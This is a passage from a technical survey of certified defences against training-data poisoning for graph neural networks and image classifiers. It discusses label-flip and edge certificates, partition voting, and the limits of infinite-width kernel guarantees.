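The time a certificate takes depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes, since each adds two or three integer variables. Most experiments use 10 labelled nodes per class. On a two-class part of Cora-ML with about 1,200 nodes, certifying one node took seconds to minutes. On the full graph, with seven classes, the exact label certificate took too long to compute, and a relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node. The feature certificate took up to ten hours for some nodes.

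Sabanayagam and colleagues used 20 labels for each of Citeseer's six classes, or 120 in all. The table gives the exact certified accuracy. SGC is a graph convolutional network without the ReLU, the same simplification that Nettack and Metattack use as a surrogate.

| Network | No flips | One flip | Two flips | Three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SGC | 65.3% | 35.3% | 9.3% | 0.7% |

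These low numbers mean that the danger is real, at least for infinitely wide networks. If they came from a bound, they might only mean that the proof was too weak. For about 84% of the nodes that the GCN classifies correctly, an attacker can change the prediction by corrupting one label out of 120, chosen for that node.

Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote a second programme for an attacker who must use one set of flips against all the nodes, and applied it to 50 test nodes at a time. On the two-class part of Cora-ML, with 20 labels, an attacker with four flips could change any single prediction of every network tested. But no set of four flips could change more than 56.4% of the GCN's predictions on average. Computing this certificate took 4.2 hours on average, and in rare cases three days.

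The share of predictions guaranteed to survive fell quickly at first, from 86.4% with one flip to 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. It then stayed between 41% and 44% for four to six flips, and dropped to 8.4% with ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other graphs and don't know the cause. One possible explanation is that the attacker's best option at the plateau is to make the model give every node the same class, which would let roughly that share of predictions survive, but nobody has tested this.

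Edges made the networks more robust to false labels. With one label flipped, a network that ignores the edges kept 66.0% of its predictions, 20 percentage points fewer than the GCN. The connections that an attacker can exploit with Metattack therefore also offer some protection when only the labels are poisoned. Gosch and colleagues found that edges also helped against feature poisoning. Graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a network without edges, even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node.

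They also tested how loose their bound is by attacking the same support vector machine with gradients computed through its training. For small changes to the features, the attack did nearly as much damage as the bound allowed. For larger changes, it did less damage than the bound allowed, and nobody can tell whether the attack was too weak or the bound too loose.

### Certificates for changed edges

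Neither of the 2024 papers covers changes to edges, the kind Metattack makes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, return to partition voting to cover them, and first show why it fails on graphs. When they split the labels of Cora-ML among 80 GCNs, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%. With 281 parts, each model would get an average of four labels for seven classes. Splitting the edges into more than 50 parts leaves hardly any connections in each, and the networks then do no better than one that ignores edges. Such a network is already immune to edge changes, so the certificate would be worthless.

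Gosch and colleagues fill in each part's missing labels and edges with guesses. Each model spreads its few labels to neighbouring nodes, then trains a network and adds that network's most confident predictions as further labels. It also predicts which nodes are likely to be linked, to replace missing edges. Each model guesses using only its own part of the data and node features that the attacker cannot change, so one poisoned edge or label still affects only one vote. They report stronger guarantees for both kinds of poisoning on several graphs, with clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

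Even so, it is hard to withstand as many changes as published attacks make. Metattack changes 399 edges in the usual test on Cora-ML. A vote can withstand that many changes only if at least 798 models take part and all agree. Each model would get about ten of the graph's 7,981 real edges, so nearly all the structure it learned from would have to be guessed.

### Looking inside the voting models

The vote of 32 to 17 was safe against only seven poisons because the proof assumed that one poison could control a model's vote. If the defender can show that changing any of the 32 dog votes takes at least three label flips, then changing the eight votes needed to alter the outcome takes at least 24 flips, so the outcome is safe against 23.

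Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, turn this into a general method. They calculate how many label flips it takes to make each model in the ensemble predict each class, then find the combination that changes the outcome with the fewest flips. They show that this is a version of the knapsack problem solvable in polynomial time. They also find conditions under which the exact label certificate for a single, infinitely wide network can be computed in polynomial time, which makes it usable on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The earlier version was practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

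On CIFAR-10, ten models certified in this way tolerated a median of up to 26.5% more label flips than 1,000 models under the old assumption. Here, knowing how training responds to a poison helped the defender more than splitting the data into 100 times as many parts. The comparison covers only label flips, and the models were infinitely wide networks trained with a regression loss.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also aims for exact certificates. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bounds the damage from backdoor attacks using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

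On CIFAR-10, a vote among models is guaranteed to withstand nine changes of any kind to the training set for half the test images, while gradient matching used 500 poisons in the standard benchmark. The gap is wide, but the two figures describe different models, since the guarantee is for the vote and the attack was on a single undefended network. Nobody has a useful certificate for that network or knows how few poisons an ideal attacker would need against the vote.

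### How wide is wide enough

The exact certificates hold for networks of infinite width. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a result that, if a network's narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, its output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Going from 1,000 neurons to a million reduces this bound only by a factor of about 16.

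The constant is a bigger problem, because nobody has worked it out. Sabanayagam and colleagues derive a more detailed bound that includes the network's depth and activation function, but they say this bound cannot be computed either, because research on these kernels has mostly ignored the constants. A defender therefore cannot check whether a particular trained network is wide enough.

They describe the certificate as "incomplete" for networks that are too narrow, which usually means that it may miss some robust predictions. But it could also certify predictions that aren't robust. For example, if the lowest possible $p_t$ is 0.1 and the real network's output can differ from the kernel's by 0.2, a certified prediction might still flip. The experiments in both 2024 papers don't test this, because every certified figure comes from the kernel rather than from a trained network of finite width.

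There is some evidence that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a reasonable guide to how real networks behave. In tests by Bissessur and colleagues, the NTK attack used the kernel to choose false labels, and these did great damage to ordinary GCNs. That is good enough for an attacker, whose poison only has to work most of the time, but a certificate has to hold for every poison in the budget, including those to which the kernel and the real network respond differently.

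Such differences are likely, because a fixed kernel leaves out part of what ordinary networks do in training. For example, retraining defeated Shafahi and colleagues' single poison by changing the network's early layers, but in an infinitely wide network the features would have stayed almost the same. For networks of finite width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the parameter limits of Sosnin and colleagues, although they say that within a few training steps these limits can become too loose to prove anything, especially when there are many classes.
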